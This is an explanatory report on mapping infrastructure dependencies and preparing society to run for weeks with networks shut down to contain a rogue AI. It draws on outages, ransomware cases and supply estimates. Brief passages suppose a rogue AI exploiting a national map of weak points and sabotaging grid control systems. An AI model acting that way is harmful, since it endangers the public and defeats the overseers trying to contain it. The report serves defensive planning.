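Mapping starts with a list of functions that people need done, such as supplying drinking water or paying wages. Functions are a better starting point than buildings and machines because several sets of equipment may be able to do the same job. The mapmakers then ask the people who run each function what they need from others to keep it going and what they would need to restart it after a complete stop.

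A service can need much more to restart than to keep running. A hospital's records system may need only electricity and cooling while it is running. To restart it, technicians may also need a login server that confirms who they are, a clock that agrees with that server's, and someone they can reach at the software company. Many organisations have probably never written these needs down, because they so rarely restart everything at once.

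The mapmakers draw each need as an arrow from a supplier to the function, then ask the same questions about the supplier. They can stop when they reach something that needs no supplier, such as a river that feeds a treatment works by gravity.

On the finished map, analysts look for suppliers with many arrows leading out of them. For example, a hospital may pay two phone companies for a main line and a backup but gain very little if both companies' cables run through the same duct. Analysts also look for loops, where following the arrows leads back to the start. Power companies use telecoms to control their substations, and telecoms companies need electricity. A loop like this can run for decades without trouble, but after a complete stop, neither side can restart unless one of them has batteries, a generator or a way of working by hand.

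Dependencies can be physical, digital, geographic or organisational. A physical dependency involves energy or materials, as when a pump needs electricity. A digital one involves information, as when a warehouse needs orders from its shops. Two services have a geographic dependency if one fire or flood could stop both, as it could if a gas pipe and a data cable cross the same bridge. Organisational dependencies involve contracts, money, rules and staff. For example, a pharmacist may have a medicine in stock but be unable to hand it over because nobody can confirm who is paying. Cutting the networks breaks only digital links directly, but the failure then spreads through physical and organisational ones, so a map that listed only what is connected to the internet would miss other services that fail.

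Engineers sometimes map individual components instead of whole services. *A linear input dependence model for interdependent networks* (2021) describes "input dependence", in which a component works only if another system supplies something it needs, such as electricity for a subway. Researchers have built this rule into models that schedule repairs after disasters. Mapping components is better for planning a restart than mapping whole sectors, but it requires details of individual lines and substations that their owners may not want to share.

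### What governments have mapped

The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes how the United States has tried for more than twenty years to list the infrastructure it cannot do without. After the attacks of September 2001, the Department of Homeland Security asked the states to nominate important sites. Its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear power plants. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered each subway station separately.

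A stricter list had 1,404 entries by May 2021, 88 of them in the top category. But in 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the officials and companies it interviewed found the results of little use. Some states had declined to take part. Several said they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if a complex system failed, which is what a dependency map is meant to show.

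The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has drawn up 55 National Critical Functions, sorted into four areas: connect, distribute, manage and supply. "Connect" includes internet routing and satellite timing, and "supply" includes drinking water. CISA uses the functions to study how a failure in one might spread to others.

This is a better starting point for a map than a list of sites. To predict the effects of a network cut, officials would also need to know which companies perform each function, which suppliers those companies share, and what each company needs in order to restart. Private companies own much of this infrastructure and hold most of that knowledge. In March 2025, the department ended the arrangements that let companies and officials discuss such matters in confidence, and later that year it closed the public version of its infrastructure data service. In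 early 2026, the government was considering a replacement for the confidential talks.

Companies have another good reason for caution, since a complete map of a country's weak points would be very useful to an attacker, including a rogue AI. It may be safest for each sector to keep its own part of the map on paper or on computers that never go online, and to share only its links to other sectors.

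Maps can also overstate the danger. During the Second World War, Allied planners tried to find the few factories whose loss would cripple the German economy. According to the Congressional Research Service, they persistently struggled to identify them, and even successful raids often achieved less than expected because the war economy adapted. People would presumably also improvise during a network cut, in ways that no map made beforehand would show.

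### Putting numbers on a chain of failures

An arrow on a map shows that one service depends on another, but not how strongly. In 2001, Haimes and Jiang proposed a way to add numbers in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*. They adapted a method that the economist Wassily Leontief had developed to calculate how a change in one industry affects the others. The result is the inoperability input-output model:

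*q* = *Aq* + *c*

Here *q* lists the share of its function that each sector has lost, from 0 for normal working to 1 for a complete stop, and *c* lists the direct losses, before any knock-on effects. The table *A* holds the strength of each dependence, so an entry of 0.4 means a sector loses 0.4 times the share its supplier has lost. Solving for *q* gives *q* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*c*, where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

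Suppose that telecoms directly lose half their function, that power depends on telecoms by 0.4, and that telecoms depend on power by 0.6. These numbers are invented for illustration. Writing *t* for the loss in telecoms and *p* for the loss in power:

*t* = 0.5 + 0.6*p*

*p* = 0.4*t*

Putting the second equation into the first gives *t* = 0.5 + 0.24*t*, so *t* = 0.5 / 0.76, or about 0.66, and *p* is about 0.26. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) presents the same model as a series of rounds, which makes it easier to see where the extra loss comes from:

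| Step | Telecoms' loss | Power's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | 0.50 | 0 |
| Power suffers from the loss of telecoms | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Telecoms suffer from the loss of power | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Power suffers again | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Telecoms suffer again | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| After many rounds | 0.66 | 0.26 |

The loop makes the loss in telecoms almost a third larger than the direct damage. Each trip round the loop adds a loss 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 times the size of the one before, so the additions shrink quickly. If that product were 1 or more, the total loss would grow without limit.

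The calculation fails for a complete cut, the case that matters most here. If telecoms directly lose everything, the equations give a total telecoms loss of 1 / 0.76, or 132%, which is impossible. Capping that loss at 100% gives a 40% loss for power, but this result depends in large part on the cap. Haimes and Jiang described the linear version as a first-order approximation to a more general model, and such approximations are usually most reliable for small disturbances.

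Finding realistic numbers for *A* is also difficult. Analysts usually start from national statistics on what industries buy from one another. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis already publishes these statistics, which *Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors. I* (2005) cites as an advantage. For power cuts, *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025) scales the purchases by each sector's output, solves for *q*, and multiplies *q* by normal output to get the monetary loss.

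But the price a company pays for a service is a poor measure of how much it needs it. Navigation satellite signals are free to use, so they don't appear in a table of purchases, although mobile networks may fail without them. Another problem is that the standard model starts from a fall in final customers' demand, as *Supply- and Output-Side Extensions to the Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructures* explains, and so traces the damage back to suppliers that lose orders. In a network cut, customers would still want the service but the company couldn't provide it, so most of the damage would spread forward to the users. The paper offers supply-side and output-side versions of the model to deal with this.

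Even with good numbers, the basic model leaves out several things that would decide how a real shutdown went:

- **Thresholds.** The model assumes that twice the damage has twice the effect. Real equipment often copes up to a limit and then stops completely.
- **Stocks.** A pumping station with a full diesel tank loses nothing when the power fails, and loses everything when the tank runs dry. How long stocks last therefore sets a limit on how long a cut can be.
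- **Time.** The solution is a final state, with no indication of whether it arrives in an hour or a month. Barker and Santos, in *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model*, add both time and stocks.
- **Substitution.** Customers may switch to a competitor or do the job by hand. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022), which itself uses the inoperability model, notes that another family, known as computable general equilibrium models, can capture substitution as well as effects that are out of proportion to their cause. Those models usually assume that buyers and sellers respond to prices, which may be a poor assumption in a week when nobody can pay by card.

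The inoperability model helps explain why loops matter, but a government should not rely on it to forecast the effects of a shutdown, or even to decide which sectors to protect first.

### Which services need the public internet

Whether a service survives a cut depends partly on whose equipment carries its data. Shops, small firms and households mostly use the public internet. Banks, utilities and hospitals often buy private lines from a phone company. These lines keep their traffic separate from everyone else's, but the data usually still passes through the phone company's cables and routers. Some products sold as private networks send encrypted data over the public internet. A few organisations, such as railways and grid operators, own fibre or radio links.

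Which services fail also depends on how the networks are disconnected. If the large operators only withdrew their routes to one another, many private lines could keep working, because they stay inside one operator's network. If an operator had to shut down its core routers to clean them, its private lines would stop. The table shows the typical effects in each case, though individual companies differ.

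| Service | Only the public internet is cut | Phone companies' private lines stop too |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Supply continues, but trading and forecasting suffer | Control rooms lose readings and remote control |
| Telecoms | Some calls work within one company's network | Little remains except radio and satellite phones |
| Water | Supply continues | Local controls run the pumps, and staff check sites by hand |
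| Payments | Online payments and many shop terminals fail | Cash remains, with small offline card payments in places |
| Hospitals | Treatment continues, but online records and insurance checks fail | Phones and links between sites fail as well |
| Food distribution | Online orders fail, and some suppliers' systems with them | Warehouses no longer know what shops need |
| Time signals | Satellite time continues, but internet time servers disappear | Satellite time continues |

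**Power** could stay on at first after the networks were cut, because generators measure the grid's frequency themselves and adjust their output within seconds, without outside instructions. The danger would grow over the following hours as demand changed and control room operators couldn't see which lines were close to overloading. Grid companies could send staff with radios to substations, if they had enough of both. If the grid did collapse, the companies would need communications to restart it.

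**Telecoms** need electricity throughout the network, and exchanges and masts can run on batteries or generators for only a limited time. **Water** companies need electricity to pump water and regular deliveries of chemicals to treat it, so a network cut would probably disrupt the water supply by interrupting power or chemical deliveries rather than by disabling the companies' own computers.

A card **payment** passes from the shop's terminal to the shop's bank, through the card company to the customer's bank, and back again. A failure at any of these links can stop it. The links between banks are mostly private, but the terminal often uses the shop's ordinary internet connection, so the payment may fail there. **Food distribution** then suffers because shops can't take card payments or send the sales figures that warehouses use to plan the next delivery. The food and the lorries are still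 there, but drivers would have to work from old orders or handwritten lists.

**Hospitals** depend on all of these services. A hospital that stores its records on its own servers could keep using them while disconnected. One that stores them with a cloud provider would have to switch to paper, and its staff wouldn't know what medicines current patients were taking unless someone had printed the lists beforehand.

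Cutting the internet would not affect **time signals** from navigation satellites. In many mobile networks, neighbouring masts have to agree on the time to within a few millionths of a second, and they usually rely on these signals, directly or indirectly, to do so. But most ordinary computers set their clocks over the network, and those clocks would drift during a cut. By default, the login system in many company networks refuses a computer whose clock is more than five minutes wrong. Security certificates also stop working after a set date. These problems would matter little on the first day of a cut, but either could stop machines from rejoining the network weeks later.

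### Rogers needed its own network to repair it

Rogers is one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, during the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade to the core of its network, its staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core routers. The core began to fail within two minutes because the routers had no protection against overload. The inoperability model lacks this kind of threshold, where equipment fails once its load passes a limit.

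More than 12 million Rogers customers lost service, most for nearly a day, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian regulator. Mobile phones, home connections and private business lines all depended on the same core network, so banks, energy companies, transport services and hospitals lost connections too. Xona Partners note that many large operators use a shared core to balance cost and performance.

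Rogers had a hidden dependency on the network it was trying to repair. Engineers normally reached faulty routers through a management network, but that network ran over the core that had failed, so they had to travel to the sites. Their phones also used Rogers, and some engineers could not talk to each other until the company sent them competitors' SIM cards. They needed about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because staff had made several changes that night and did not know which to undo.

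Emergency calls failed because Rogers's masts kept transmitting after its core network went down, so many phones stayed connected to Rogers instead of switching to another company's network. Rogers took almost four hours to warn the companies that route emergency calls, and the firm that distributes public alerts heard about the outage from the media.

The debit payment company Interac also lost service. A contributor to NANOG (2024), a mailing list for network operators, wrote that Interac's payment system connected only through Rogers. If that is right, anyone could have found this dependency beforehand by asking Interac who its suppliers were. The loop in the repair system would have been harder to find, because each part belonged to a different team's routine work.

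A phone company that disconnected itself to contain a rogue AI could lock out its own engineers in the same way. Rogers has since built a separate management network and given its emergency teams phones on other networks. According to the CRTC's *General Information* page on the outage, Rogers told the regulator in July 2026 that all the measures Xona had recommended were in place and working. But backup connections through competitors would fail in a national cut, so the engineers would need radios or a dedicated line.

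### Change Healthcare stood between hospitals and their money

Change Healthcare handles insurance checks, prescriptions, claims and payments for American hospitals and pharmacies. It processes 15 billion transactions a year and touches one in three patient records, according to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned* reports that the company handles nearly 40% of all medical claims.

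On 21 February 2024, criminals encrypted Change Healthcare's systems, nine days after breaking in. Its owner, UnitedHealth, immediately cut the connections to Change's data centres, without yet knowing how the criminals had got in. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive told the Senate that the cut had been extremely disruptive but right, and that nobody had found any sign of the malware beyond Change. UnitedHealth had contained the intrusion by isolating a company that a whole sector relied on, so the case is a small version of what a government would face with a rogue AI.

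Hospitals still had their staff, beds and computers after the attack, but many could no longer get treatments approved or send bills because they relied on Change Healthcare to process them. The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care* (2024) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals between 9 and 12 March, in which 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, 94% reported a financial effect, and a third said the attack had disrupted more than half their revenue. The association represents hospitals and had an interest in emphasising the harm to them, but UnitedHealth's response also points to severe damage. By late April, the company had advanced more than $6.5 billion to hospitals, doctors and other providers.

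Hospitals could switch to another clearing house, a company that passes claims to insurers, but switching was slow. In the same survey, 67% of hospitals called it difficult or very difficult, and 81% said their workarounds had been only somewhat successful, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack*. Pharmacies recovered faster because UnitedHealth had put them first. By 7 March, 15 days after the attack, 99% of them could process claims again. UnitedHealth had also moved work to Change's competitors, according to Witty, but a national network cut would take those competitors offline too.

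Change's backup systems were not isolated from its main ones, so the attack hit both, Cybersecurity Dive reported. This delayed the restoration, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*.

Disruption outlasted the supplier's outage. In the survey, 60% of hospitals said they would need between two weeks and three months to get back to normal once Change was fully working. Their answers must have been forecasts, because Change's services were still only partly restored in March, but they are plausible because staff had weeks of unsent claims to enter. A map of what each service needs to restart should therefore include the time and staff needed to clear the backlog.

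### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and an internal network of the National Security Agency. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that neither the government nor the companies had found any evidence of a link or a cyberattack. The outages therefore don't show one failure causing another, but they are useful for a dependency map because several organisations each discovered a weak point of their own.

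The FAA's outage had the most visible effects. On the afternoon of 13 November, a flood of data on its telecommunications network disrupted radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of its 22 regional control centres. The FAA stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 to 8:15 p.m. PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026) describes this as only the second nationwide stop since the September 2001 attacks. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA's statement, reprinted in Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), says the stop did not directly cause all of them.

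The FAA traced the flood to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where its contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. So control centres across most of the country had a hidden dependency on equipment at two remote sites working properly. In mid-November investigators were still looking for the root cause. Unnamed sources in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) blamed a network update that led to a reboot and a crash.

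All this happened on the FAA's own network. A private network can keep a service running when the public internet fails, but a fault that starts inside it can still spread to every site it connects. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked the two sites, which was a small-scale form of isolation. The outage was only partial, as some radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working. All of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely.

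Several of the other outages began with maintenance. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing over the summer, and Apple blamed an internal update. The NSA's network went down during scheduled work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that staff had been patching weaknesses in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and that some systems did not come back up as expected. The NSA had evidently not known that some of them would fail to restart after the changes. A faulty CrowdStrike security update caused a similar problem on a much larger scale in 2024.

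Removing a rogue AI would mean changing and restarting huge numbers of machines quickly. Some would fail for reasons unrelated to the AI, and technicians would have trouble telling ordinary faults from sabotage. Engineers at Rogers misdiagnosed a fault for hours after only a few changes in one night, even though nobody was attacking the network.

### Finding hidden dependencies before an emergency

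In each of these cases, the people in charge learned about the dependency from the outage. Interviews would have uncovered some of these dependencies, but staff can't report the ones they don't know about. A more reliable method is to disconnect something on purpose, at a quiet hour with someone ready to reconnect it, and write down what stops working. Xona Partners recommends that all network operators simulate failures for this reason.

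An organisation can begin by disconnecting one office or one supplier, then try a full restart of a system it can spare for a night. Several organisations can later disconnect together to find problems that separate drills would miss, such as two of them each planning to borrow the other's generator or phone line. These drills cause some disruption, so hospitals and grid companies would have to run most of theirs on copies of their systems. A drill of a few hours would also miss later failures, such as a certificate that expires in the second week or a chemical delivery that doesn't arrive in the third. To find those, planners would have to check contracts, stock records and expiry dates one by one.

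## Keeping people supplied while networks are down

How long a society can leave its networks disconnected depends above all on whether it still has electricity. While the power is on, water pumps run, cold stores stay cold and lorries can refuel, so the main problems are calling for help, paying for things and knowing where goods are needed. If the power fails too, many homes lose water within a day or two, and most fallbacks need a generator. Gruetzemacher considers power generation the most dangerous infrastructure to lose, and would shut it down only in the most extreme incidents.

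No large country has gone for weeks without any networks, so the timeline below is an estimate based on known stocks. How long those stocks last also depends on how people behave, since panic buying can empty a shop in an afternoon and rationing can make the same goods last for weeks.

### If the power stays on

Within an hour of a shutdown, the people in most danger would be those who need an ambulance and cannot call one. In September 2025, a failed upgrade at the Australian phone company Optus blocked hundreds of emergency calls over about 13 hours, and officials linked at least two deaths to it. If all phone networks stopped, ambulances and fire engines could wait at street corners that residents already knew about, and broadcasters could tell people with battery radios where to go. Both measures would have to be arranged beforehand.

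After **a day**, many people have money in the bank but no way to spend it. A cash machine normally refuses a withdrawal if it cannot reach the customer's bank. In Sweden, customers use cash for only about one shop purchase in ten. Petrol stations still have fuel, but many pumps won't start until a bank approves the card. *When Trucks Stop, America Stops*, a report by the American Trucking Associations, estimated that stations would begin to run dry within a day or two if deliveries stopped. The association lobbies for hauliers and assumed that every lorry would stop, so this is closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a network cut.

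The same report forecasts food shortages after about **three days**, starting with fresh food. In a network cut, the lorries could still drive, but some shops might not open. In July 2021, an attack on a software supplier disabled the tills of the Swedish supermarket chain Coop. The chain closed about 800 shops, many for several days, although they had food on the shelves. Medicines last a little longer. German law requires ordinary pharmacies to stock enough for about a week of average need, and hospital pharmacies enough for two weeks.

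Within **two weeks**, water companies may run short of treatment chemicals. The trucking report says plants typically receive chlorine every 7 to 14 days, and estimates that clean water would run out after two to four weeks without deliveries. A design standard shared by several American states recommends space for at least 30 days' supply of chemicals, but plants may not keep that space full. If treatment stopped, people with electricity or gas could still boil their water.

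Employers also run short of money to pay staff and suppliers. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health studied hospitals that applied for and received emergency funding after the attack on Change Healthcare. It found that their revenue from Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, fell by an average of 66% over six weeks. Medicare paid most of them more in relief than they had lost. A government could do the same during a network cut, but it would need a way to deliver the money.

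At **three months**, the outcome depends on national reserves and on supplies that can't be stored that long. Members of the International Energy Agency that import oil must hold the equivalent of 90 days' net imports. Finland requires companies and hospitals to hold three to ten months' supply of many essential medicines. But donated platelets, which help blood to clot, last only about a week, and the radioactive material for many hospital scans decays within days, so hospitals need suppliers to coordinate regular deliveries of both. Farmers may also miss the sowing or fertilising season if their orders have not arrived.

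A well-prepared country with electricity could therefore probably feed most of its people for three months, though medical care would get worse and the economy would be badly damaged. This assumes that people can still work out who needs what without computers.

### If the power goes too

Losing electricity speeds up almost every shortage. Backup power also varies widely from one site to the next, as the table shows.

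| Time since the power failed | What fails | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Lifts, traffic lights, most tills and fuel pumps | Hospital generators start within seconds |
| 1 day | Most mobile masts, and water where pumps have no generator | Norway requires 2 hours of battery at masts in towns and 4 elsewhere; large data centres usually hold at least 12 hours of fuel |
| 3 days | Chilled food, sewage pumping and some hospitals | A German standard asks hospitals for 24 hours of fuel; American hospitals must plan for 96 hours without outside help but need not store that much fuel |
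| 2 weeks | Most hospital care, dialysis and water treatment | Only sites that receive fuel deliveries |
| 3 months | Production of fuel, fertiliser and medicines | National reserves, where depots can still pump fuel |

Hospitals need only a small part of a country's diesel. A generator supplying one megawatt burns about 270 litres an hour, or 6,500 litres a day. A hundred hospitals each drawing one megawatt would need 650,000 litres a day, which 18 large road tankers could carry. Delivering the fuel is harder, because depots need electricity to load the tankers and somebody has to decide which hospital comes first without being able to phone them.

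Power cuts have killed people even when help could arrive from outside. About 90 more people than usual died in New York City during the blackout of August 2003, which lasted little more than a day there, according to Anderson and Bell's *Lights Out* (2012). After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, many households had no electricity for months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in just under six months, or nearly one in a thousand inhabitants. The hurricane itself caused some of these deaths, but Puerto Rico also received food, generators and engineers from places that still had power. A country whose neighbours had also lost power would get much less help.

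A plan for disconnecting should therefore protect the grid before anything else. *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks* (American Hospital Association, 2026) describes one way to do this. CI Fortify, which CISA began in May 2026, asks operators of essential services to disconnect from suppliers and business networks before an attack reaches their operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. A power company that did this in time could keep generating electricity while the rest of the country took its networks down. If the AI was already in the control systems, engineers would have to either run the grid by hand while they cleaned those systems or shut the grid down.

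### Food after a loss of industry

The most detailed projections of food supply without infrastructure come from researchers at or close to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a nonprofit. These projections assume an event much worse than a network cut. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) assumes that electricity grids fail worldwide and factories stop making fertiliser, pesticides and fuel.

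The researchers fitted a statistical model to the yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, which together supply 57% of the calories people eat. The model divides the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across and relates the yield in each to fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, as well as climate and soil. The researchers then reduced the industrial inputs in the model. In the first year, when farmers still have stocks to ration, yields fall by 15–37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks are gone, the losses reach 35–48%, and up to 75% in some of the most industrial farming regions. The researchers think these losses are probably underestimates because they had no suitable data on improved crop varieties.

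*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) uses the yields for the later years to calculate the effect on trade. The model starts from 2022 trade data and assumes that all of a country's exports fall by the same percentage as its yield, and that no importer finds a new supplier. Most countries then lose 25–50% of their food imports. For wheat the typical loss is 20–30%, but some countries in Africa and Europe lose 40–60%. By comparison, *Country-level food production shocks* reports that world food production has fallen by more than 5% only once in 63 years.

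The rule leaves out prices, food stocks and government decisions. An exporter with a third less wheat might keep all of it at home, which would leave importers worse off than in the model. But people could eat much of the maize and soya now fed to animals.

Only a small part of the projected harvest losses would apply to a network cut that spared electricity. Fertiliser plants and refineries could keep working if their staff could run them in isolation, and crops would keep growing without the internet. Even a three-month cut during sowing should do less damage than the first year in Moersdorf's scenario, so 15–37% is best read as an upper limit. The projections could be too optimistic about imports. Jehn's model assumes that ships still sail and buyers still pay, but a network cut would disrupt bookings, customs and bank transfers, which could stop imports for weeks even after an excellent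 harvest.

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) instead assumes that the United States loses all its farming and foreign trade but keeps its infrastructure, and examines how fast industry could produce food in other ways. Those foods would be hard to make in a long power cut. Moersdorf and colleagues consider substitutes such as protein from microbes fed on natural gas, but they regard adapting traditional farming as the main remedy because most of the substitutes depend on industry.

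Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest area in which to make society more resilient to a shutdown, because much of the research already exists. But most of that research covers food production, whereas a network cut would disrupt distribution first. Aid agencies plan for about 2,100 calories per person per day, which is roughly 0.6 kilograms of grain. Ten million people would need about 6,200 tonnes a day, or 250 lorry-loads. People wouldn't want to live on grain alone for long, but a country with fuel, full grain stores and a paper list of delivery points could prevent starvation with a small fraction of its lorries.

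### Deaths when hospitals lose their computers

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock computers and demand payment, have shown what happens when a hospital suddenly has to work without its computers. The best study is *Hacked to Pieces?* by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026). Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), reports that in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38% among patients already in hospital when an attack began. The number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

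An earlier version of the paper, by McGlave and colleagues, describes the method in detail. It uses Medicare records to study 74 attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers compared patients who were in hospital on the day of an attack with patients discharged in the five weeks before it. Patients still in hospital tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so to correct for this the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals elsewhere in the state that had not been attacked.

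In that version, the death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points, or a fifth, from about 3.7% to 4.5%. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers instead compared the attacked hospitals with hospitals attacked later, the increase was 36%. In attacks severe enough for the press to report diverted ambulances or delayed care, it was 36–55%. They found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients may have died in hospital instead of soon after leaving it, or the effect may have been too small to detect over the longer period.

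British evidence on whether the WannaCry worm harmed patients is mixed. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found about 6% fewer admissions a day at infected hospitals but no increase in recorded deaths, which they called a crude measure of harm. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a higher mortality index in 2017. That index covers a whole year and the attack lasted about a week, so the higher mortality may reflect other problems at hospitals with outdated computers.

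McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, which took in nearly all the emergency patients whom the attacked American hospitals could not treat. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, cites a smaller study with a more worrying result. Among people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near an attacked one. The numbers were probably very small, since one such survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%.

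In their review, Straw and colleagues identify two groups at particular risk. The first is people who need treatment within minutes or hours, for instance after a stroke or serious injury. The second is people, including many with cancer or diabetes, who depend on digital systems for continuing care and can deteriorate quickly without it. At one cancer service, visits for infusions such as chemotherapy initially fell by 63%. Staff elsewhere had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. The team also collected 184 Reddit posts about harm to patients, including accounts of deaths when pagers and electronic doors failed. Doctors on the team checked the posts for relevance but could not confirm what had happened.

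The review puts the total from Neprash's study at 69–76 deaths among Medicare patients over six years. If the published version covers the same 163 hospitals, that is a little under one death for every two hospitals. At that rate, 5,000 American hospitals would have slightly over 2,000 deaths, about a quarter of the number of Americans who die on an ordinary day. This is only a rough estimate. A hospital in a network cut might still have its own working computers, which would save lives. But it would have no unaffected neighbour to send patients to, the cut could last much longer than an attack, and the estimate leaves out everyone not on Medicare.

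### Tonga's five weeks without a cable

On 15 January 2022, a volcanic eruption broke the only undersea cable connecting Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 105,000 people, to the rest of the world. For the first few days, hardly anyone abroad could reach Tongans. The phone company Digicel restored some international calls within about a week, but Tongans had only limited satellite links until engineers repaired the cable on 22 February. The outer islands depended on a separate domestic cable, which took about a year and a half to repair.

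Tongan society did not break down. Local people cleared the ash from the airport's runway by hand, and ships and aircraft from Australia, New Zealand and elsewhere brought water and other supplies. Getting money was a more persistent problem. Tongans working abroad send home the equivalent of around two-fifths of the country's annual output, and their families could not easily collect it while banks and transfer companies were offline.

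Tonga shows that people can live for weeks with very little internet, but this would be much harder in a large economy. Most Tongan households grow some of their own food, and local power stations run on stored diesel. The country had also lost its cable for nearly two weeks in 2019, so officials had some practice with satellite links. Above all, everyone who helped Tonga still had working networks, so Australian and New Zealand officials could order goods, load ships and pay suppliers as usual. In a worldwide cut, or even a cut across one continent, the helpers would be cut off too. It is also difficult to tell which of Tonga's hardships came from the lost cable and which from the eruption's ash and tsunami.

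### Working by hand, by radio and on paper

**Manual operation** has worked in a real attack on a power grid. In December 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They then ran parts of the system manually for months. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and enough people knew how to use them.

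CISA wants American operators to be able to do something similar. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it advises them to prepare to operate safely in isolation "for weeks to months" and to practise switching to manual work. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* adds that planners should assume that phones, internet and suppliers are unreliable and that attackers already have some access to the plant. It also warns that software may not restart if its licence requires it to contact its maker's server. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* adds that remote monitoring and cloud tools may be unavailable too.

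In July, CISA and allied agencies published a guide to building permanent isolation points into industrial facilities, so that staff know in advance where to disconnect (Plumb, 2026, *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks*). The guide sets targets for operators, but nobody has shown how many could meet them.

**Radio** can replace urgent calls but can carry little else. Norway's emergency services have their own radio network, with at least eight hours of backup power at every mast and 48 hours at about 15% of them. Such a network has too few channels to handle all of an economy's orders. If 5,000 shops each needed two minutes to read out an order, ten channels would be busy for almost 17 hours. Warehouses would do better to repeat last week's delivery automatically and keep the radio for exceptions.

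Hospitals can keep going on **paper**, as Ireland's health service did for months, but they work more slowly. At the American hospitals in the ransomware study, outpatient revenue from scans and other imaging fell by 44% in the first week. Staff working on paper also lose the automatic warnings about allergies and dangerous doses.

**Rationing** works without computers but takes time to set up. Britain registered its population on 29 September 1939 to issue identity cards and ration books, and food rationing began more than 14 weeks later, on 8 January 1940. At that pace, a country that started from nothing when it cut its networks would be ready to ration after the three-month mark. If it had already printed the books and kept an up-to-date paper register of residents, it might need only days. Until then, shops could limit how much each customer bought.

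### Paying by card without a connection

A bank card can work offline because its chip and the shop's terminal can check each other using cryptographic keys stored on both. The chip can also check the customer's PIN. The terminal stores the payment and sends it to the bank when the connection returns. It cannot check offline whether the customer has enough money, so banks limit the number and size of offline payments, and many terminals have offline payment turned off. Payments by phone app usually need a connection.

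Sweden has gone further than most countries in preparing for network outages, partly because it uses so little cash. In 2025, its central bank, the Riksbank, agreed with banks, card companies and retailers to let people buy food, medicine and fuel offline with a physical card. They aimed to have this in place by 1 July 2026 and to cover disruptions of up to seven days.

The financial risk of such a scheme is modest. If ten million people each spent €15 a day for a week, shops would accept €1.05 billion in payments without checking anyone's balance. If 2% of that were never paid, the loss would be €21 million, which a government could afford to guarantee. These figures are invented, but even a loss ten times larger would be small compared with the damage if shops had to turn customers away.

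A national clean-up would take much longer than seven days. After the first week, terminals could run out of storage, and people whose wages had not arrived would be spending money they didn't have. Somebody would need to collect the stored payments, perhaps on a freshly made memory device, and carry them to a clean computer at the bank. The terminals might also be infected, so the bank's computer would have to reject everything except payment records in a fixed format. The scheme also needs working tills, so offline cards would not have reopened Coop's shops in 2021.

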